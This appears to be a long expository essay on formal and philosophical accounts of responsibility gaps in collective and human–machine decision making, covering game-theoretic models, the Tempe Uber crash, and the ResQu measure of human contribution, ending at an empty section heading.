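Suppose three self-driving cars approach an intersection and collide only if all three make the same choice. If they choose in the order a, b, c, both b and c are responsible for any collision, because b could have done the opposite of a, and c could have done the opposite of both. Changing the order does not help, since the cars are interchangeable. Naumov solves this by hiding a's choice from b. Car b then has no action that it knows will prevent a collision, so only c is responsible.

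The drawback is that b can no longer reliably prevent the crash. Suppose each car that knows how to avoid a collision still fails to do so 1% of the time, independently of the others. If b can see what a did, a collision happens only when b and c both fail, which is 1 time in 10,000. If b cannot see, and half the time happens to do what a did, a collision happens 1 time in 200. Making it clearer whom to blame therefore leads to 50 times as many crashes. An organisation could also misuse the method to protect a manager by making sure nobody tells the manager anything that would call for action.

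Hiding information can also create gaps. Suppose two players choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice, and a match counts as the harm. Neither player can guarantee a mismatch or knowingly make a match certain, so nobody is responsible if they match. Shi's theorem about two agents therefore no longer holds.

Shi and Naumov also argue that, when agents lack information, no proper definition of seeing-to-it can rely on the structure of the game tree alone. If both players choose heads, each has made sure that at least one head appears, so both should be responsible for that. Now suppose nature determines whether an insect on the floor is dead or asleep, and a person sprays it with insecticide without knowing which. If the insect was already dead, the person is not responsible for its death. The two situations have the same tree except for the names of the actions, but the verdicts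 should differ.

### Responsibility for the gap

A third approach is to keep the procedure unchanged and identify who could have ensured that somebody would be responsible. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the programme committee chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair did not assign it, there is a responsibility gap, and the chair is second-order responsible for the missing review. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is also a second-order gap.

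To define this precisely, let G(0) be the set of all harmful outcomes. For d = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- An agent is d-order responsible for an outcome in G(d − 1) if the agent could have guaranteed that the result would not be in G(d − 1).
- G(d), the d-order gap, contains the outcomes in G(d − 1) for which no agent is d-order responsible.

First-order responsibility is thus ordinary counterfactual responsibility, and G(1) is the ordinary gap. Suppose factories A, B and C choose in that order, and each holds 20 kg, which is enough to kill the fish.

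| Who dumps | First-order responsible | Second-order responsible | Third-order responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only C** | C | – | – |
| **B, and perhaps C, but not A** | nobody | B | – |
| **A, and perhaps others** | nobody | nobody | A |

The first-order gap contains the two outcomes in which A holds back and B dumps, and the four in which A dumps. B could have ensured, by holding back, that C would be responsible if the fish died, so B is second-order responsible for the first two. The other four form the second-order gap. A could have avoided this gap by holding back, so A is third-order responsible for those four outcomes and the third-order gap is empty.

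The order of responsibility does not measure how much blame an agent deserves. A is only third-order responsible for dumping a load that was certain to kill the fish, whereas C is first-order responsible for doing the same when the others held back. In this example, Shi's seeing-to-it test gives a simpler answer because it always identifies the first factory to dump. Higher orders are more useful in the Montana case, where both direct tests fail. The legislature is second-order responsible because it could have passed the bill. The board is also second-order responsible because it could have supported clemency, which would have left the governor responsible for the result.

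Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in a fixed order, each seeing what came before, the n-order gap is empty as long as the harm was avoidable. Because the harm was avoidable, some combination of choices avoids it. If everyone except the last agent followed that combination, the last agent could have avoided the harm and is first-order responsible. If everyone except the last two agents followed it, the second-to-last agent could have followed it too. Doing so would have ensured that either there was no harm or the last agent was responsible for it, so the second-to-last agent is second-order responsible for any outcome in the first-order gap. Repeating this argument back to the first agent takes at most n orders.

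Shi had proved a weaker bound for all turn-based games, including those where an agent acts several times. If a game has N outcomes, the gap of order N − 1 is empty, because each further order removes at least one outcome from the gap. With ten agents who each choose once between two actions, N is 1,024, so Shi's bound is 1,023 and Jiang and Naumov's is 10.

No fixed order is enough for every game. Shi and Naumov describe a manager who sends a product down one of two assembly lines, where any worker can ruin it. The first worker on the line could not have guaranteed a good product, because later workers might have ruined it anyway. Longer lines require a higher order before the first worker counts as responsible. In the game of matching heads or tails, no order shrinks the gap, because neither player can guarantee avoiding it.

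The main alternative is to blame a minimal coalition. Suppose all three factories have 20 kg, A holds back, and B and C both dump. Once A had held back, B and C together could have saved the fish, so they are responsible as a group. Jiang and Naumov prefer to hold B alone second-order responsible, because members of a group can blame each other. This is reasonable here, since the fish were already certain to die when C dumped. But higher orders do not always remove diffusion. If A, B and C have 20, 10 and 10 kg and A holds back, B and C are both first-order responsible when they dump.

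### Checking a real procedure

Before designers fix a procedure, they have to find out whether it has a gap. Shi shows that this check is quick if they have already written out the whole tree, taking time proportional to the tree's size. But the tree is enormous when there are many agents, even if the rule is as short as "at least 16 of the 30 members must agree". Jiang and Naumov therefore examine how hard the check is when a compact logical formula describes which outcomes are harmful.

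| Property to check | Complexity |
|---|---|
| **No diffusion** | Π2-complete |
| **No gap** | Π3-complete |
| **No diffusion and no gap** | Π2-complete |
| **No gap left after counting responsibility up to order d** | Π(2d + 1)-complete |

The number after Π counts the alternating "for every" and "there is" steps in the question, starting with "for every". A procedure has no gap if for every harmful outcome there is an agent with an action that avoids the harm for every choice the later agents might make. This has three steps, so it gives Π3. A procedure has no diffusion if, for every harmful outcome and every pair of agents, at least one of the two had no safe action, meaning that for every action that agent could have taken, there is some later response that leads to harm. This has two steps, so it gives Π2. Each higher order of responsibility adds two more steps, so second-order gaps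 give Π5.

"Complete" means that the check is as hard as any problem of that form. Jiang and Naumov conclude that no efficient method exists. This depends on P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Surprisingly, checking for both defects together is easier than checking for gaps alone, because a procedure with neither defect has a simple structure. Whenever harm occurs, one agent must have had a safe action available, and that agent's choice must have determined the outcome. If later agents could still have changed it, one of them would sometimes have shared the responsibility. Confirming that the agent's alternative was safe therefore requires examining only one of the ways the later agents might have acted.

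These results describe the worst case. A committee of five that votes yes or no has only 32 possible combinations of votes, which a computer can list immediately, and if all votes count equally, only the number of yes votes matters. The difficulty is more serious for automated systems in which many agents follow irregular rules. Designers who only need somebody to be responsible at some order can skip the check if each agent acts once and sees all earlier choices, because Jiang and Naumov's theorem guarantees that somebody will be.

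### Blame, safety and fairness

These results all concern who counts as responsible, and they do not show that people or machines do less harm when someone is responsible. Having agents decide in order may well reduce harm, because it gives later agents useful information. Suppose two cars crash if they make the same choice. If they choose at random and at the same time, they collide half the time, but if the second car sees the first one's choice, it can avoid every collision. This benefit does not depend on blaming anyone. Higher-order responsibility, by contrast, does not change what anyone can do, so it reduces harm only if agents behave better because they expect blame.

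Removing diffusion can make a procedure more dangerous. Although people who share responsibility may leave it to others to act, as Naumov worries, they also protect against one another's mistakes when each of them can prevent a disaster. Naumov describes the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles, in which the president must authorise the launch and two officers must then turn keys six feet apart at the same moment. Removing the diffusion would require that no more than one of the three could be certain of stopping a launch. It can also restrict who gets to decide. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* proves that if someone must be responsible for every result, a two-agent procedure without diffusion must be a dictatorship, and one with more agents must be an elected dictatorship.

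It may also be unfair to make the last person responsible for a danger that others created. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns of "moral crumple zones", a term from Elish (2019) for situations in which human operators absorb liability for failures they could not have prevented. The counterfactual test offers some protection, since under it the last person is responsible only if they could have prevented the harm. But the test does not account for how difficult this was, so a driver with half a second to brake is as responsible as one with ten seconds, as long as braking would have worked. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, which discounts blame by the cost of avoiding the harm, is fairer in such cases. Naumov also suggests that the new field may need to consider this cost.

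*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that research on multi-agent systems has concentrated on determining who is responsible and neglected what happens before and after. It calls for agents that can give and demand accounts of what happened, and use them to improve how they work. Putting Ann last, for instance, is only useful if she knows before the competition that matching the costumes is up to her. If the team then fails because nobody told her what Bob and Charles were wearing, asking her for an explanation would reveal what to fix.

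## Responsibility gaps when one of the agents is an AI system

Even if a decision procedure leaves exactly one agent responsible for every harm, there can be nobody to blame when that agent is a machine. Since 2004, philosophers have debated, mostly without formal models, whether this kind of responsibility gap exists.

### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If someone burns their house down with a candle, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have no reason to expect candles to explode. Similarly, an operating manual describes what a machine will do, which gives operators control over it and responsibility for the results.

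His argument that this breaks down for learning machines has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about how it would behave.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine have that control and knowledge.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. Matthias never argues for the third premise. He says in a footnote that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship, and in *From coder to creator* (2009) he proposes five criteria under which a machine could have purely legal responsibility.

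Most of Matthias's 2004 argument supports the second premise. In one example, a lift system learns from the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but could not have predicted this delay. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. Human supervision often does not solve this, because the machine may be too fast or may have information that its supervisor lacks. In another example, a program diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist available to check its results.

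Developers of today's language models usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model does not learn during use in quite this way. The second premise does not depend on learning during use. Matthias also points out that people cannot read a neural network's knowledge directly from its connections and can only infer it by testing how the network behaves.

The argument is weakest in its treatment of statistical knowledge. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform badly, but says in another footnote that this knowledge does not guarantee against errors and so does not help answer the question of responsibility. Yet people are often responsible for harm when they knew only its probability. For example, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though he did not know that this particular journey would end in one.

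### Sparrow's version for weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime.

Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility. The programmers are not responsible if they were careful and warned the army about the system's limits, because an autonomous system can make choices that they neither intended nor predicted. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The machine did choose it, but Sparrow thinks that an agent can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires the capacity to suffer. He adds that if a machine could suffer in this way, its destruction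 would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use. He holds that fighting with a weapon is permissible only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, because fighting without that condition treats the enemy like vermin. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

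Sparrow's case against blaming the officer is less convincing than the rest of his argument. He accepts that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, so unpredictability alone does not excuse the officer. He argues that autonomous weapons differ because they choose their targets, and compares them to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them fully but too little to be responsible themselves. But the comparison can also support blaming the officer, since a commander who sends children into battle is plainly to blame for doing so, and it would be strange if the children's limited autonomy reduced that blame. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that the military chain of command can solve the problem.

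### Removing the machine from the list

The argument is easy to state formally. For each harmful outcome z, let R(z) be the set of agents who pass the chosen test, and let E be the set of agents who are fit to bear responsibility. Then

gap = { harmful z : no member of R(z) is in E }.

If E contains every agent, this is the ordinary gap, in which nobody passes the test. Removing the machines from E adds to the gap the outcomes for which only machines passed. The machines remain players in the game, so removing them from E never makes another person pass.

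Suppose only factory A holds enough pollutant to kill the fish. A's manager first decides whether software or an employee will control the valves, and the controller then decides whether to dump. The table shows the results of the counterfactual test.

| Who controls the valves and dumps | Passes the test | Responsible if software is not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee** | employee | employee |
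| **Software** | software | nobody |

The manager does not pass in either case, because whichever controller they chose might have dumped. But the manager could have given the valves to the employee, which would have ensured that a person was responsible if the fish died. If only people are eligible, the manager is therefore second-order responsible for the gap in the last row. If the manager could also have locked the valves shut, they would have had a guaranteed way to save the fish and would be responsible in the ordinary sense.

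Sparrow's officer is in the second position if the army could have kept the aircraft on the ground. Grounding it prevents the bombing whatever the aircraft would have chosen, so the officer is counterfactually responsible for the massacre. The counterfactual test therefore uses a different notion of control from Sparrow's. It requires only that the officer could have prevented the killing, whereas Sparrow thinks the officer must have controlled the choice of target.

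The result also depends on whether the modeller treats the machine as a player or as part of the environment. A player may do anything the rules allow, but if engineers know that the software dumps only when a tank is more than half full, the modeller can replace the player with an equation. A manager who could have kept the tank below that level then had a guaranteed way to save the fish. In this kind of model, the better people understand a machine, the more they can be responsible for what it does. Matthias's second premise amounts to the claim that nobody can write such an equation for a learning machine, though someone may still be able to give the probabilities of its actions.

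### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but Uber's automated system was driving. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

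The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, because she was looking away throughout the trip. It also found that an inadequate safety culture at the Uber division contributed. Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these were off while Uber's system was driving. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system did not recognise Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian, and Uber had not designed the system's braking to avoid an imminent collision. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the investigators also assigned part of the blame to Herzberg and the regulators.

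Only one of these parties, the operator, faced criminal charges. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Naumov models the crash as a game between a human driver and an autopilot. When an object appears in front of the car, the driver can stop or pass control to the autopilot. The autopilot can then stop or return control. If it returns control, the driver can stop or hit the pedestrian.

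If neither stops the car, both are counterfactually responsible for the death, because each could have prevented it. Naumov also holds the driver responsible for seeing to the death, because her last choice made it certain. Under Shi's stricter definition, she did not see to it, because she could not guarantee the death at the start, when the autopilot could still have stopped the car.

Even if we rule out blaming the autopilot, this game has no responsibility gap, because the driver remains responsible. The table shows what has to change for a gap to appear.

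| Version of the game | Counterfactually responsible | If the autopilot may not be blamed |
|---|---|---|
| **Naumov's game** | driver and autopilot | driver |
| **Control returns too late for the driver to stop** | driver and autopilot | driver |
| **The driver has no earlier chance to stop either** | autopilot | nobody |

In the second version, the driver is responsible only because she could have stopped when the object first appeared. In the first two versions, removing the autopilot from the list leaves her with all the responsibility, even though the autopilot had the same power to prevent the death. When a person is behind the wheel, this problem is more likely than a gap. The gap that Matthias describes arises only if the car's passengers have no chance to intervene and the model leaves out everyone who built the car or put it on the road.

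### Naumov's redesign

Naumov wants to remove the diffusion of responsibility between the driver and the autopilot. He describes the car's control system as moving repeatedly between two states. In the driving state, the autopilot either keeps the car safe or makes a mistake and crashes. In the checking state, the autopilot either keeps driving or hands control to the driver, who can then drive safely or crash.

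Under the existing design, if the autopilot hands over and the human crashes, both are counterfactually responsible, because the autopilot could have kept driving safely. In Naumov's redesign, the human controls the checking state and decides when to take over. The autopilot can no longer guarantee safety, because the human might take over and crash. If that happens, only the human is responsible.

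A drawback of the redesign is that the human can be responsible for crashes that occur while the autopilot is driving. If she has let the autopilot continue at least once before it crashes, she is counterfactually responsible, because she could have taken over and driven safely. The autopilot is not counterfactually responsible, because it never had a strategy that would have prevented a crash whatever the human did. It is still responsible for seeing to the crash, so under Naumov's combined rule the two share responsibility. If blaming the autopilot is ruled out, the human alone is responsible for every crash, whoever was driving, except one that occurs before her first chance to take over, for which nobody would be responsible.

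The redesign also resembles the arrangement that failed in Tempe. Naumov's original game assumes that the autopilot returned control before the collision, but the NTSB describes Uber's system as controlling the car. The redesign gives the human the same job the operator had, which was to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Making the operator solely responsible would have made her more likely to see Herzberg only if the prospect of blame had kept her eyes on the road.

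The game also has no player for Uber. Suppose we add the company as a player that moves first and decides whether to leave Volvo's emergency braking switched on. If the braking would have stopped the car in time, Uber had a guaranteed way of preventing the death and is counterfactually responsible along with the driver. If the braking would only have made the death less likely, Uber is not counterfactually responsible but may be responsible for creating an unacceptable risk.

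The autopilot may also have been unable to stop, even though its brakes worked. It did not recognise the pedestrian in front of it, so under the usual knowledge condition it had no strategy that it knew would save her. It would then not be responsible even if machines could be blamed, and the relevant decisions would be those of the engineers who determined what it could recognise.

### Which premise to reject

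Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects the second premise for autonomous weapons, arguing that commanders can have enough control over them to be responsible for the harm the weapons do. Commanding human soldiers, who make their own choices, does not free officers from responsibility either. This argument works well when a commander has good information about how a weapon behaves and could have decided not to use it, but less well for a junior officer who has no choice about which weapon to use and no access to its test results.

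Christian List rejects the third premise, at least as a claim about all possible machines. In 2021 he compared AI systems with organised groups such as companies, which are also non-human agents. If a company can be responsible because it meets the conditions that he and Pettit set for group agents, an AI system that met them could be responsible too. The comparison also challenges Sparrow's view that only an agent that can suffer can properly be punished, since courts fine companies, which cannot suffer. But a company has its own money to pay fines and compensate victims, while AI systems normally have none. List recommends allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on their liability.

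Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, because he thinks responsibility takes several forms. As Da Silva explains, some writers separate accountability, which makes someone a proper target of blame, from answerability, which requires someone to give reasons for what happened. Tigard suggests that answerability can deal with some cases where nobody seems accountable. For example, an engineer who deserves no blame for a misdiagnosis can still explain how the program reached it. Da Silva objects that an explanation does not obviously help a victim who needs redress. Recognising more forms of responsibility can also create more gaps, because each form may be missing on its own.

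In 2022, Peter Königs accepted the argument for the sake of discussion but argued that defenders of responsibility gaps have not said clearly when gaps occur, and that neither their consequences nor the rules of just war give us strong reason to worry about them. If Königs is right, Sparrow's extra premise is false. It does seem too strong as a general rule. Most people at risk would presumably prefer a weapon that killed far fewer civilians, even if it was harder to identify someone to blame for the deaths it did cause.

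Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that the three premises describe a gap. They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame, as with some accidents, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly at fault. They think the main question is whether the machine's level of risk is acceptable.

This is the most useful of the replies, and a calculation with Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of blameworthiness supports it. Suppose an autonomous weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking people who are surrendering on any mission. An officer who orders one mission could have reduced that chance by only 0.001, so the officer's degree of blameworthiness is at most 0.001 if the attack happens. That seems far too little for a massacre, which is a gap in Da Silva's sense of a mismatch between intuitions and what a theory can assign. But now consider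 the general who approves 10,000 such missions. If the missions are independent, the chance of at least one unlawful attack is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995.

The general could have prevented this by refusing approval, so the general's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1 if refusing would have had few drawbacks. This holds even though nobody could have predicted which mission would go wrong. The statistical knowledge that Matthias dismisses is therefore enough to make somebody highly blameworthy for accepting the risk, though not for the choice of a particular target. Someone who accepts a low risk because every alternative would kill more people deserves much less blame or none.

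### A claimed impossibility theorem

In the preprint *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that some gaps are unavoidable. They consider systems in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. In their hospital example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a physician, whose decisions feed back into the diagnostic program.

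They measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. The diagnostic program scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the treatment program scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The theorem uses the lowest score in the loop, here 0.175.

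Tibebu and Shemtaga require any division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: an agent has a share of responsibility for an outcome only if it had a causal effect on that outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: an agent's share is no greater than the probability that the agent could have assigned to the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
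- Completeness: the shares for each type of outcome add up to 1.

Their main lemma states that if the lowest autonomy score is L, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − L. These are outcomes that only agents in the loop affect. By attributability, only those agents can be responsible, and by the foreseeability bound each has a share of at most 1 − L. In a loop of n agents, the shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − L). This is less than 1 whenever

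L > 1 − 1/n,

so completeness then fails. With three agents, the threshold is about 0.67. If L = 0.8, each share is at most 0.2 and the total at most 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of the responsibility unassigned. The hospital is well below the threshold, with a maximum total of 3 × 0.825 = 2.475. A loop with no human in it, or a system with no loop, is outside the theorem.

The threshold rises with the size of the loop, to 0.9 for ten agents. A hospital whose three-agent loop had a score of 0.8 could therefore meet the requirement by extending the loop to ten agents. This is odd, since involving more people usually makes it harder to say who was responsible.

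### Why the theorem does not show what it claims

The last step of the proof is arithmetically correct, but the axioms conflict even when no AI system is present. Suppose a lone driver takes a corner too fast, knowing there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, and hits someone. Completeness requires the driver's share to be 1, but the foreseeability bound limits it to 0.01. The axioms also conflict if the driver gets round the corner safely, because the driver foresaw that outcome with a probability of only 0.99, which limits the share to 0.99.

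No division of responsibility can satisfy both completeness and the foreseeability bound if there are more types of outcome than agents. For a given set of actions, the probabilities that one agent assigns to all the possible types of outcome add up to 1, so the probabilities of n agents add up to n. Together, the two axioms require the agents' probabilities for each type of outcome to add up to at least 1, so the total must be at least the number of types. For example, no division between two people who might cause no harm, a minor injury or a death can satisfy both axioms, however well the two understand the situation.

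Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to show that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the probabilities the agents foresee add up to at least 1. They justify this assumption with the NESS test, but that test identifies which actions were causes and implies nothing about how likely anyone thought the outcome was.

The fault lies mainly in the foreseeability bound. Excusing people for outcomes they could not have foreseen is reasonable, but it does not mean that responsibility can never exceed the foreseen probability. Someone who loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins it, fires at another person and kills them is surely more than one-sixth responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a principle from tort law under which liability depends on the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. That probability is judged after the harm has occurred,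 so it can be close to 1 even if the harm was very unlikely beforehand.

Separately, the lemma's proof is flawed because people in the loop can have little information about what an autonomous machine will do and still assign a high probability to the outcome. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Low mutual information is used to conclude that people must assign the outcome a low probability. Suppose the treatment program prescribes a dangerous drug in 90% of cases, for reasons the physician cannot see. What the physician observes about a particular patient may provide no information about whether the program will prescribe the drug to that patient. But a physician who knows the overall rate can foresee the prescription with a probability of 0.9, even if the program's autonomy score is 0.8 and the lemma allows at most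 0.2.

An inequality in the preprint's own appendix confirms this. In simplified form, it is

foreseen probability ≤ overall probability + √(information / 2).

If the information is zero, the foreseen probability can still be as high as the overall probability, which is 0.9 here. With little information, a prediction stays close to the overall probability, which may be high or low. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the bound in their lemma follows from combining this inequality with their model of how machines act, but the combination does not remove the overall probability. The full proof in the appendix repeats the mistake by treating a machine whose reasons are private as one whose actions are hard to predict.

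The proof that only agents in the loop affect the outcome also has a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that changing an outsider's action does not change the equations that govern the agents in the loop. But it can change the inputs to those equations. For example, a hospital manager who tells the physician to accept the treatment program's advice affects the outcome without belonging to the loop, and could bear some of the responsibility that the theorem leaves unassigned.

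Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 artificial systems with random autonomy scores and random connections between five humans and five AI agents. They found unassigned responsibility in every system above the threshold and in none below it. This result was guaranteed because they calculated the unassigned amount from the formula 1 − n(1 − L), which is positive exactly when L is above the threshold, 1 − 1/n. The experiment could have revealed an error in the program but not in the axioms or the lemma. They acknowledge that it tests only the model's internal consistency, and that applying the model to real systems would require measuring the autonomy of AI agents in use.

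The preprint's claim that transparency cannot solve the problem is true only because of how the preprint defines autonomy. Under this definition, a tool that helps a supervisor understand an AI agent's beliefs lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy, and may bring the system below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga count this effect as reduced autonomy rather than improved oversight, although the agent may be as free to act as before.

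They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions above the threshold, perhaps with a version of the Shapley value. The Shapley value would assign all the responsibility, but it could also do so among individuals, because it does not limit anyone's share to the probability they foresaw. Removing that limit solves the problem without coalitions, including in the case of the lone driver.

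## Measuring a person's contribution and blame in work shared with a machine

A person who works with a machine can have the final say over every decision and still change almost nothing. The tests for individual responsibility do not detect this, because they depend on what the person could have done, not on what they added. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure the person's contribution, which it calls causal responsibility.

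### How much the machine leaves unexplained

The measure uses entropy, which is how information theory expresses uncertainty. If the possible actions have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …).

The result is measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Let Z be the final action, and let Y be everything the machine observed, concluded and recommended. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. The person's contribution is

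H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

It is 1 if knowing Y does not help to predict the action, and 0 if Y settles it.

Suppose a factory inspector accepts or rejects items with the help of an alarm that goes off for half of them. She follows the alarm 90% of the time, both when it goes off and when it stays silent. She then rejects half of all items, so H(Z) is 1. For someone who knows what the alarm did, one action has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so

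H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 log2 0.9 + 0.1 log2 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

Her contribution is 47%, although she departs from the alarm only one time in ten. The table gives her contribution for other cases.

| How often she follows the alarm | Alarm goes off for half the items | Alarm goes off for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 100% | 100% |
| **90%** | 47% | 69% |
| **99%** | 8% | 16% |
| **100%** | 0% | 0% |

The figures for 90% and 99% rise when the alarm is rarer because her actions in those cases become more predictable overall. This lowers H(Z), while the uncertainty about her actions that remains once the alarm's output is known stays the same.

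The formula doesn't measure who was right. An inspector who overrules the alarm when she spots its mistakes contributes 47%, and so does one who overrules it equally often because she isn't paying attention. Agreement doesn't count as contribution either. If a doctor would have made every diagnosis correctly alone, and a program always reaches the same diagnosis, the doctor's contribution is 0. For an inspector who rejects everything, both entropies are 0 and the ratio is undefined.

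### The final say without much influence

In Douer and Meyer's main example, a weapon system classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and a human operator decides whether to fire. The machine and the operator observe different evidence, and each has a sensitivity, which measures how well it can distinguish targets from non-targets. The operator knows how reliable the machine is and makes the best use of both sources of evidence.

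If the operator and the machine's designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is, the operator's contribution falls toward zero as the machine becomes more sensitive than the operator. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, it drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive, and is very close to zero once the machine is more than three times as sensitive. The operator can still overrule every recommendation, but a rational operator hardly ever has a reason to. Apart from timing, it makes no difference whether the weapon needs the operator's approval to fire or fires unless the operator stops it.

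The operator contributes more if they and the designers disagree about how serious different mistakes are, because the operator then has to correct for the designers' priorities as well as the machine's errors. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's contribution rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the two differ by a factor of more than ten in how much evidence they require before calling something a target.

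Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop does not give anyone meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre describe an operator who sits in an isolated room and authorises a strike every time a light goes on. The operator's contribution is zero, yet the operator passes the counterfactual test for every strike, since refusing would have prevented it.

These results do not conflict. The zero means that a wire from the light to the trigger would have had the same effect as the operator, but the operator may still have had reason to refuse. If they knew that the light was often wrong, pressing the button was a serious fault, so a low contribution alone does not excuse someone. A low contribution is better evidence against an employer or a government that describes such a post as human control.

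The model also assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time, so it cannot account for learning or fatigue unless it is recalculated for each period. Applying it to traffic is difficult because road users move continuously. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that such interactions need a different measure, based on how much one agent's movement reduces the actions available to others.

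### Calculated, measured and self-reported contributions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, aided by a red or green light from an automated classifier. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two classifiers, the first 50 mainly for practice.

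In the first experiment, half of the 60 students had an easy version of the visual task and half had a hard one. All 60 used both a weak classifier and an accurate one. In the second experiment, 30 students had the hard version and used two accurate classifiers, one so cautious that it flagged 65% of the good items.

The calculated contribution is what the model predicts for a perfectly rational person. The measured contribution comes from applying the formula to the students' actual choices. The self-ratings average three answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much the students had relied on the classifier or could have managed without it. Higher ratings mean a larger contribution by the student.

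| Visual task | Classifier | Calculated | Measured | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| **Easy** | accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| **Hard** | weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| **Hard** | accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| **Hard (second experiment)** | accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| **Hard (second experiment)** | accurate but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the calculated and measured averages correlated at 0.98. The classifier's accuracy had a much larger effect on the measured contribution than the student's own accuracy did (partial eta squared of 0.69 against 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no effect).

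The strong correlation is somewhat misleading, because it shows that the measured and predicted contributions rise and fall together, not that they are close. Where the machine had the clearest advantage, the situation that matters most for policies about keeping humans in the loop, the students contributed over 30 percentage points more than the model predicted. These students overestimated their own ability. Together with the classifier they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the classifier alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by always following it. A regulator who set a minimum human contribution could end up rewarding this kind of interference.

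The self-ratings also followed the measured contributions closely, with a correlation of 0.94. But the three questions were about reliance, not blame. In another question, students rated whether, with this classifier, "a human remains responsible for the classification process". Those with the hard task and the accurate classifier gave this an average of 4.3 in the first experiment, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer rescaled the answers before comparing them and found the same pattern in both. Because the questions differ, the original scores only loosely suggest that people can hold someone responsible for a process to which that person adds little.

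People may also judge their contribution less accurately outside such a simple task. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested whether drivers' sense of responsibility in partially automated cars was related to how often they took over and how far the car strayed from a reference path. The data confirmed neither relationship. In exploratory results, drivers seemed to feel more responsible after late or forceful interventions than after subtle ones.

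### What an average leaves out about one accident

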